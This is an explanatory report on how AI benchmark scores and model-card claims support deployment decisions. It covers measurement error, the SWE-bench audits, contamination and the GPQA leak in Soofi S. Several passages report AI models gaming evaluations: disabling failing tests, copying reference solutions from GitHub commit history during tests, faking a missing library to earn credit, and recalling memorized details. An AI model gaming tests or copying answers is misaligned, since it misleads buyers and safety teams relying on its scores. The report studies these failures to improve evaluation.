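# AI performance benchmarks and model-card claims: when reported scores support a deployment decision

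## What a benchmark score is and how it reaches a model card

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed grading method that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model bug reports from real software projects and grades each repair with the project's own tests. AI developers publish the scores in launch posts and in model cards, which are documents that describe a model, its intended uses and its test results. Long model cards are called system cards and can exceed 250 pages. Other people use the scores to make deployment decisions, which are choices to release, buy, install or rely on an AI system for a particular use. For example, a firm might decide to let an AI agent manage its web servers.

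AI benchmarking predates today's models. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA helped bring on a long slump in AI funding, because the best AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. In 2012 another benchmark, ImageNet, helped end the slump when a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin at classifying images.

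A benchmark score can be read as claiming that a model got this result on this test, that it has some ability, or that it will work in a given use. Each claim needs evidence that the previous one doesn't. The way a score is produced explains why, as the following example will show. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a score of 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. R&D World (2026) reported this alongside 83.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

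### From tasks to a printed number

Making a benchmark starts with choosing the tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports that Terminal-Bench has 89 handwritten tasks in fields such as system administration, security and data science. For version 2.0, the makers dropped easier tasks and aimed to hold the leading models under 50%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. Because the tasks were selected this way, Fable 5's score of 84.3% does not mean that it can do 84.3% of command-line work. The score also shows how fast a hard test can become easy. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer tells them apart, as when four rival models all score 98% or 99%.

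Each Terminal-Bench task consists of a written instruction, a sealed software environment, a test script that grades the result, and a reference solution. The UK AI Security Institute's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* explains that grading is all or nothing, so an agent that passes nine out of ten checks earns no more than one that passes none. Most benchmarks grade more simply. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer, while 17.1% used a second AI model as judge.

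Graders have bugs like any other software. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports an audit of 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection then in development. An automated check flagged 14, and human reviewers confirmed defects in 12 of those. In one case, the instruction omitted a condition that the grader required. The reviewers also found faults that the automated check had missed, including a wrong reference answer. Defects like these can make a model lose points for correct work.

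A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator needs a harness, the software that sets the model's prompts, tools, memory, time limits and retries during a test. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI can both serve as harnesses. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that Terminal-Bench results describe a model and its agent software together, because the software can change the result. *HARBOR* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model passed 15 tasks with the harness's optional features off, 17 with five of them on and 12 with all eight on. Luck could account for much of this five-task spread, but it is instructive that the model did worst with every feature on.

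The evaluator also picks an effort level, which sets how much computation a model spends on a task before it answers. A score measured at "max" effort does not describe how the model performs for a buyer who runs it at "low" to save money. More effort does not always improve the score. Anthropic corrected an entry in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 two days after publishing it, because the model had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at high effort, not at max.

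The evaluator then runs the benchmark several times and averages the results. Digital Applied (2026), summarising page 253 of the card, gives Anthropic's default as max effort and five trials. If Terminal-Bench followed that default, 84.3% represents 375 passes in 445 attempts. Anthropic copied its competitors' scores from their own cards rather than re-running their models, and the 83.4% for GPT-5.5 came from Codex CLI. The table therefore compares scores from two different harnesses, and the 0.9-point gap between the models equals less than one task out of 89.

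### How far luck moves a score

The standard error is an estimate of how far a score would typically vary if someone repeated the measurement. For a test with pass-or-fail tasks, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula, where p is the share of tasks solved and n the number of tasks:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model solves 80 of 100 tasks, p is 0.8 and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 72% to 88%. The formula treats the 100 tasks as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, and a different draw would have produced a different score. For Fable 5's score of 84.3% on 89 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of 3.9 points. This is an upper bound, because averaging over trials removes some of the noise.

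Repeating the same tasks can reduce the standard error only so far. Suppose the evaluator runs the same 100 tasks five times and counts 400 passes in 500 attempts. Putting n = 500 into the formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points, which is too low. If the model solves the same 80 tasks every time and fails the same 20, the four extra runs give no information about how it would do on other tasks, and the standard error is still 4 points. Real models are less consistent, so repeats do help by averaging out the luck in single attempts. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of solving a task is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. Four attempts per task then halve the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds of it. The rest comes from the choice of tasks, and only adding new tasks will reduce it.

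It is easy to mistake repeated runs for separate tasks in published figures. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% for Fable 5's successor on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and lists 267 tasks. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) confirms that this version of the benchmark has 89 tasks, a third of that number, which suggests that each task was run three times. A reader who treats the 267 as separate tasks would calculate a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Using 89 gives 3.8 points, and the correct value is between the two.

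Related tasks cause the same problem. Miller found that when a test asks many questions about one passage of text, the correct standard error could be three times the naive one.

If two models were run on the same test, the evaluator can compare them more precisely by subtracting their results task by task, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. This requires the results for each task, which a table of averages does not contain. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed one public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

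### What model cards were for

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. One failure they had in mind was commercial face-recognition software that could not detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a Black researcher at MIT, and whose documentation did not warn users. In a card of one or two pages, developers would state the model's intended uses and users, and list out-of-scope uses as on a warning label ("not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens"). They would also describe how they evaluated the model, including which data they used and why, which measures they chose, and what equipment or surroundings might change the result. They would break results down by subgroup, both singly and in combination, so that a reader could see error rates for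 women, for older people and for older women. Mitchell and colleagues named organisations deciding whether to adopt a model among the card's readers.

A smile detector, one of two examples in the 2019 paper that proposed model cards, has a short list of uses, unlike a general-purpose model. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the 2019 template also has no dedicated place for safety tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is one of the later attempts to fill such gaps.

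Developers largely decide for themselves which benchmarks to report. Tests that rivals already report are attractive because they allow comparison. A test is less useful in a launch post once leading models all score near the maximum. Automated grading also influences the choice because it is cheap and can cover thousands of answers overnight. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that this draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. Some developers also add their own tests. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5, which included a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark but no results for other companies' models and no description of what the benchmark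 contained. Such a score may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check it, so a buyer cannot judge how much weight to give it.

### Who acts on the scores

Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around the tool. To show that buyers do use such scores, he cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The survey describes more careful buyers than the imagined director. Companies increasingly used outside rankings as "an initial filter", then turned to in-house tests, trials and feedback from staff. One buyer said, "you still need to assess yourself." The survey's example of an outside ranking, LM Arena, orders models by users' votes, not by their results on a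 fixed set of tasks.

The survey is decent evidence that scores shape shortlists, but it is no evidence that companies deploy on scores alone. The firm also has an interest in the market. In its next survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) disclosed that the firm invests in OpenAI. They added that they had not sampled respondents at random and may have over-represented companies further along with AI.

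Developers also use test results to decide what they may release under their own safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its risk assessment partly on the finding that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. An error in measuring either model would carry over into that assessment.

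Governments use benchmark scores as both buyers and regulators. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST drafted guidance for readers including government buyers, titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST hopes that better reports will inform procurement, but concedes that benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. Regulators have begun to set conditions for evaluations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to show that their results are reproducible and hold outside the test.

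### Three claims, three kinds of evidence

"Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1" is a claim about what happened in a particular test. To support it, the developer has to state the versions of the model and the test, the harness, the effort level and the number of trials, and the grader has to work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also asks evaluators to keep full logs, because models sometimes find shortcuts, such as disabling a failing test or opening a solution file left in the environment. With this information, another laboratory can repeat the run. More trials can make the measured score as precise as needed. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 calls a model's score on the benchmark's own questions benchmark accuracy, and separates it from generalized accuracy, the score the model would get across all questions of the same kind.

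The claim "Fable 5 is good at system administration" covers more than the 89 tasks, so it is subject to the full uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Contamination also matters here. It is a model's exposure to test questions or answers, during training or the test, which can inflate its score. If the training data included a forum post with the solution to a task, the model may pass by recalling it, and the score would then be an accurate record of the run but poor evidence of skill.

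The claim also needs construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, for which the examiners pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam is weak evidence of how the model handles large numbers. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked for such mismatches by ranking 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two tests of the same thing should rank the models more similarly than two tests of different things, but often they did not. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with one another. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, nominally a measure of social bias, were closer to those on the reasoning tests than to those on the other bias tests, yet BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias result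 in a commercial release. Desai and colleagues left out tests with several turns of interaction, so their results do not apply directly to Terminal-Bench, but they are a good reason to ask for the same check there.

Whether the claim "Fable 5 can look after our web servers" holds depends on the firm's own software, the instructions its staff write, and what happens when the agent fails, none of which a general test contains. All-or-nothing grading gives a harmless failure the same score as a deleted database. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that tasks in earlier terminal benchmarks often differ from developers' ordinary work. The paper introduces a competing benchmark, so its criticism calls for some caution, but it is consistent with the 2025 review, in which fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

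Evidence for this claim has to come from the use itself or something close to it. Fortune (2025) describes how the software company Salesforce wrote its own benchmark around the work its sales and service staff do. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that NIST's ARIA programme adds attacks by testers and field tests with human users to the usual model tests. The strongest form of evidence is external validation, in which outsiders test a system on data or users that its developer did not choose. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST started a programme of this kind in 2026, using test data that developers cannot see beforehand. It first covers models that handle images and text. The firm with the web servers can do a small version itself. It could run fifty of its own unpublished past repair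 jobs through the harness, at the effort level it means to pay for. At an 80% success rate, the standard error would be nearly 6 points, which is a wide margin, but the test would measure performance on the firm's own work.

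## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: how two standard coding tests failed audits

From August 2024 until early 2026, launch posts for new models usually reported a coding score from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI, which had created this version of SWE-bench, then stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. In both tests, engineers had found many tasks that could fail correct code, and models had scored higher than they could have by solving only the sound tasks.

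SWE-bench scores were used in safety assessments as well as marketing. OpenAI included the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking dangerous abilities, as one sign of how well a model could work without supervision. A safety team relying on a score that is too low could miss an ability the model has, while inflated scores mislead buyers.

### How a bug report becomes a test

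Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue, a bug report or request posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The issues come from 12 open-source Python projects, whose developers had already resolved them. Each fix came in a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which also contained new tests. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch without seeing the tests.

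The patch must then pass every test in two hidden sets, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after that fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else.

This method yields realistic tasks with little effort, but the developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix that they already knew. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion the model cannot read, so a fix that only made the setting work would fail.

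To remove tasks like this, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 problems drawn at random from the original benchmark. Three developers separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 on whether its description was too vague and on whether its tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a problem if any of the three gave it a 2 or more on either question. The screening removed 68.3% of the problems, mostly for unfair tests, and left about 539. From these, OpenAI chose 500, keeping as many of the slowest tasks as it could and picking the rest at random.

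The best score for GPT-4o, then a leading model, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which explains some of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the developers removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the resulting audit of 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked anything they flagged.

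The engineers found that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable programmer. In 49 of them, the tests required details of one specific implementation. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The remaining seven had other faults. All 82 had passed review by three people in 2024.

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a correct patch can fail over an implementation detail. The issue is a request for Pylint's diagram-drawing program to use type hints, which are notes in the code that state, for example, that a value is text. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name, but the name does not appear in the issue. A patch that draws correct diagrams but gives its helper a different name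 fails because the test file crashes on import.

A task from the mathematics library SymPy has hidden tests for fixes that its description does not mention. The function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, in which only the remainder after division by p matters. When a is divisible by p, x = 0 is a solution, but the function missed it. The task description reports only this bug, but the original pull request fixed three separate issues with the function, and the hidden tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

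If nobody can pass the 82 flawed tasks fairly, the highest fair score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best models were already close to that in February. In April, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected partners. Even if the model solved every other task, it must have passed about 52 of the 82 flawed ones. The ceiling is not exact, because some of the 82 were very hard but not impossible, and a model might guess a name like `get_annotation`, although 52 would be a lot of correct guesses.

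The audit also left out the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably, so it could not show how many of them had tests that were too weak, or had unfair tests that o3 passed because it had seen the answers.

### Answers in the training data

OpenAI first suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that it had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the website-building toolkit Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model put one in, with the written justification that "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

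To see how widespread this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every problem in Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, its description, the developers' fix and the tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to elicit the answer, and could reword its prompts or write the opening of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the answer itself, and OpenAI staff then read the examples it published.

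All three models could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the task text for some problems. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code verbatim. Gemini received only the ID of a Django task and replied with the new rule for checking usernames and the line numbers where it belonged.

This is strong evidence that all three models were trained on some of the problems. It is weaker evidence about how much that affected their scores, because OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 problems each model could recall. A model that reproduces an answer when prompted for it over 15 turns may also not recall it during an ordinary run. The `edit_only` case is better evidence on this point, because the recall happened while GPT-5.2 was solving the task. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training is plausible, but the published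 examples do not measure that effect.

### SWE-bench Pro and the second audit

Scale AI had designed SWE-bench Pro to avoid both problems. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these, 731 are public, 858 are held back to check for overfitting, and 276 come from the private code of startups. The public tasks use projects with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute software built on the code to share their source. Scale hoped this requirement would discourage AI companies from training on the projects. The licences are a legal deterrent at most, since anyone can still download the code.

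For each task, people also wrote a list of requirements and, where relevant, named the functions and classes that the tests would call. In principle, this prevents the Pylint problem. The tasks are larger as well, with an average fix of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5 had the highest initial score, 23.3%.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, also moved to Pro, announcing in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would track the new test. When OpenAI recommended Pro in February 2026, it said that its contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases in Pro than in Verified, and no complete fix reproduced word for word.

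Within eight months, the top score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. The Decoder attributes the 80.3% to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports OpenAI's audit of those tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Two reviews of the 286 then ran in parallel. In one, AI agents that could run the code and search the project investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five software engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised the result as about 30%.

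The faults were of four kinds:

- Overly strict tests insist on details of the implementation that the task does not state.
- Underspecified prompts leave out behaviour that the tests require and that a programmer could not reasonably infer.
- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour. In a task from the book catalogue OpenLibrary, which The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes, the instructions asked for one space and the hidden test expected two.
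- Low-coverage tests check so little of the requested feature that incomplete work passes.

Low-coverage tests inflate scores, and the other faults cause correct work to fail. The true share of broken tasks could be above 30%, because nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter passed. OpenAI retracted its recommendation and did not name a replacement.

### How models pass broken tasks

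The table shows the minimum number of flawed tasks a model could have passed to reach its reported score, assuming it solved every sound task.

| | Verified | Pro, agent review | Pro, engineers' review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Judged flawed | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Score from solving all the other tasks | 83.6% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Reported score | 93.9% (Mythos Preview) | 80.3% (Fable 5) | 80.3% (Fable 5) |
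| Points that must come from flawed tasks | 10.3 | 7.7 | 14.4 |
| Flawed tasks passed, at least | 52 | 56 | 105 |

By the engineers' count, at least 105 of the 587 tasks that Fable 5 passed were broken. The real number is probably higher, because 105 is exact only if Fable 5 solved every sound task, which few models do.

Weak tests explain part of this. In 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, the fault the engineers chose most often was low test coverage, which makes a task easy to pass. Even if Fable 5 passed all 69, it must still have passed 36 of the remaining 180 (one in five), where the fault tends to make correct work fail.

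Good guesses could explain some of those 36. An unstated detail is often the obvious choice to someone who knows the project, and a model can learn the project's conventions for function names and error messages from the surrounding code. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives some evidence of this from Verified. Four of its tasks required an unstated choice, such as a fixed order for a list, and nearly all of the best coding agents passed them anyway.

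Memorized training data could also explain the gap, as could copying during the test. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the solution from a project's commit history, the record of past and later changes to its code. Scale later reported a larger case, in which a leading model it did not name had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost passes equal 15.6 points on the public set, more than the 14.4-point gap. Copying can therefore have an effect large enough to explain the gap, though this does not show that Fable 5 copied anything.

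The reviewers may also have been too harsh on some tasks. To tell these explanations apart for Fable 5, researchers would need its result and the reviewers' verdict on each task, but Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish the verdicts. Aggarwal and Hu propose an experiment that would help, in which researchers prompt models for the unstated details, with and without access to the project's code, and compare models released at different dates. A model that supplies a detail without seeing the code is more likely to have memorized it than inferred it.

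### Scale's reply and other audits

Scale largely conceded the point in October 2026, when it released a repaired benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper from Scale and the AI company Reflection AI, reports that 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours reviewing flagged tasks. The project repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89.

Those 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but this figure and OpenAI's 30% count different things. In 247 of the 480, the main problem was in the grading software or the test environment, and another 21 were classed as miscellaneous. The other 212 had a fault in the instructions or the tests. They make up 29% of the benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's figure, although the categories do not match exactly.

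One of the repaired tasks comes from the security scanner Vuls. Agents followed the instructions and reported an application as "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". Once the instructions said to drop ".app", all five systems the team tried solved the task, which none had solved before. In a discarded task from the software tool Flipt, the tests covered only the error cases of a new cache, so a function that always reported failure would have passed.

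When a task's instructions did not match its tests, engineers rewrote the instructions and left the tests unchanged. A second engineer who had not seen the original task then wrote a solution from the new instructions alone, and the repair went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The team also blocked agents' internet access during the test and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the environment. Grading this way caught agents that had faked a missing software library, which would have earned credit under the old grading.

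On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and Fable 5.1 scores 99.1%. Within months, the one-fifth failure rate implied by Fable 5's 80.3% badly overstated how often the best models fail at such work, partly because of the graders. Some of the rise comes from newer models, and some from instructions that now state what the tests require. Memorization may also raise the scores, because the fixes were public before the developers trained these models. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol stops copying during the test but cannot undo exposure in training.

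Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University checked both benchmarks without using either company's audit to pick the tasks. They had two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read each task's description and tests and judge whether a reasonable, correct fix could fail. They first tried the models on 206 tasks whose quality was already known from human reviews and agents' results. The models flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. They then flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of the public tasks in Pro. The share of tasks Scale had earlier repaired and OpenAI's estimate are both close to the Pro figure, which is reassuring because the three methods were so different.

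In the Purdue study, Aggarwal and Hu also had an AI model loosen the strict tests on the flagged Verified tasks. They ran the loosened tests on 2,186 patches that had failed the originals, and 61% passed. A looser test lets more patches through even when the original was fair, so they also made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. There, 29% of failed patches passed, and many of those appeared to be incomplete fixes. Counting all the newly passing patches as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each of the top 30 entries on the Verified leaderboard. Those figures are upper limits because some of the patches may not be correct fixes.

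Overly strict tests lowered scores on Verified, but weak tests raised them. The Purdue paper cites the SWE-ABS project, which wrote stronger tests for Verified that rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the same 30 entries. All 30 entries changed rank under the stronger tests, and loosening the strict tests changed the rank of 28. The two errors partly cancel in the total, but the leaderboard would have given a buyer little basis for choosing between two neighbouring entries.

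VentureBeat reports that the startup Datacurve had already measured both kinds of error on Pro in May 2026. Datacurve took 30 random tasks, ran ten combinations of model and settings three times on each, and had an AI judge decide whether each patch solved its problem. Pro's graders rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time. The rates for DeepSWE, Datacurve's own coding benchmark, were 1.1% and 0.3%. The exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that Pro's graders made more errors, because Datacurve was promoting a competitor to Pro and its 900 attempts covered only 30 tasks.

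DeepSWE avoids some of Pro's problems by design. Its 113 tasks are new, according to Epoch AI, and people wrote the graders to check what the software does rather than how it was built. However, *TestJack* (2026), an audit of several coding benchmarks, classed 29 of the 113 prompts as underspecified because each left out a requirement that most successful models then skipped. This fault is milder than Pro's, since those models still passed, but it leaves unclear what a complete solution should have contained.

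### What a memorization screen can show

AI developers know that models may remember public coding tasks. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 reported a SWE-bench Pro score with a note that labs had seen evidence of memorization, and that Anthropic's post for Claude Opus 4.7 reported scores with a similar footnote.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic tried to measure the effect. A Claude model compared every patch with the developers' fix and estimated the probability that the tested model had reproduced the fix from memory. It looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches would have worked, or a distinctive comment copied from the original, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program searched for long stretches of matching comments. Anthropic removed a problem if either method flagged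 any attempt at it by any of the models compared, then recalculated the scores.

Before screening, Mythos Preview led the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on Verified and 24.4 on Pro. At a cut-off of 0.7, the screen removed between 8% and 15% of each benchmark and reduced the lead by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic also found a substantial lead at every other cut-off. This is good evidence that copied solutions do not explain the lead.

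It is much weaker support for the 93.9% itself. A screen that looks for copied code would probably miss cases where a model has memorized one crucial detail, such as `edit_only`, and generated the rest. Removing memorized tasks also doesn't fix faulty graders. Anthropic found signs of memorization in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version of the test. It noted that Mythos Preview's pass rate held steady as flagged problems were added back, while the older models' rates fell, which is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder problems. A few pages later, the same card describes Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage".

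### OpenAI's interest and the missing labels

OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting Pro. Fable 5, a competitor's model, was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the audit appeared in the same week as OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models did unusually badly on Pro. In the Artificial Analysis coding index, GPT-5.5 running in Codex had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. The Decoder reports that when Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, GPT-5.5's overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, although Fable 5 still came first with 77.

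That is reason to be suspicious of the timing, but little reason to doubt the finding. Scale had a strong interest in defending its benchmark, yet it repaired or discarded more tasks than OpenAI had called broken. The Purdue figures also support the finding. OpenAI had also publicly criticised Verified, which it had built itself.

The better complaint is that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. Ganhotra argues for a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with a description of the human review, what it removed, any unstated details the tests rely on, the checks for leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the developer would report a second score for that part. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks.

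For Fable 5, the second score could cover the 482 public Pro tasks that OpenAI's engineers did not judge broken. A company choosing between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could then see how much of the gap between them remained on those tasks. Anthropic could calculate that score from its existing runs in an afternoon if OpenAI released the list of tasks.

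## Leaked test questions: GPQA, BrowseComp and tests rebuilt from scratch

On SWE-bench, models had memorized some fixes in training and copied others during the test. Any benchmark with public questions is open to both kinds of contamination. Developers search the training data for the first kind and read the test logs for the second. Both checks missed leaks in 2026, and two developers had to correct their published scores.

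### A science test in the training data

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions that people cannot easily answer with a web search. Its Diamond subset has 198 questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, and reported that it scored 43.4% on GPQA Diamond. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, scored 33.8%. The consortium addressed its report to people "deciding what to actually deploy", and a company choosing an open model for scientific text could have counted this lead in Soofi S's favour.

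The consortium had also disclosed its training data, and outside readers found reworded GPQA questions in it. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain how they got there in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. Late in training, the team gave the model QA-base, a collection it had built from 25 standard benchmarks. Many benchmarks have a "train" part with practice questions and a "test" part with the questions used for scoring. The team wanted only the practice questions, which it reworded in English and German. But GPQA has no practice questions, and the hosting site Hugging Face lists the whole test under the default label "train". The team's software selected questions by label, so it took the entire test. The model then trained on QA-base for ten epochs, or complete passes.

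Nobody on the team noticed. QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data in that phase, and the GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of about 22 questions. This 11.1-point rise did not look odd because the model gained 18.3 points on the coding test HumanEval and 9.0 on MMLU-STEM, a test of science and mathematics, over the same period.

Some of that rise was probably real learning, but the report describes no training run without the leaked questions, so it is unclear how much. A comparison with Nemotron gives a rough idea. Soofi S leads Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, but on the report's other English tests of knowledge, reasoning and science, it scores between 1.3 points below Nemotron and 1.8 points above it. This suggests that the leak caused much of the rise. It is not proof, because Soofi S also leads by 15 to 17 points on competition mathematics, where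 the report describes no leak.

### What the leak did to the capability index

The report's opening chart ranked models on a Capability Index made from five groups of results: code, the school mathematics test GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, an English total and a German total. The team divided a model's score in each group by the best model's score, then averaged the results. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had the best GPQA Diamond score in the report's tables, 50.0%, so Soofi S would get 43.4 / 50.0 = 0.87 for that group, compared with 0.65 at its earlier score of 32.3%. Averaged over five groups, the difference adds about 0.04 to the index, or 4 points on a scale of 100. If the model would otherwise have stayed at 32.3%, that is the most the leak could have added directly. It may have added a little more through the English and German totals, which also included GPQA.

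The consortium corrected the report by dropping GPQA and recalculating the totals for every model. This is fair to the competitors, but it does not give the index Soofi S would have had without the leak. GPQA was the weakest of the model's five groups even with the leaked questions, so dropping it raises the index by two or three points on the published scores, whereas a clean GPQA score would have lowered it.

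The team also withdrew its results on a "held-out" group of tests, because GPQA was in that group. It disclosed that the same labelling mistake had let in three more benchmarks, although it had never reported scores on them. But in the revision announcing GPQA's removal from all tables, the team still printed the GPQA rows and still credited the lead over Nemotron mainly to a training phase rich in reasoning problems.

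In The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), project members cite the incident as evidence that openness works. They have a point, since outsiders could not have searched a closed model's training data. The article also reports that the company Ellamind confirmed the model's results on test data it had withheld. This is useful evidence but not external validation, because Ellamind belongs to the consortium and employs some of the report's authors.

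### Why overlap filters miss reworded questions

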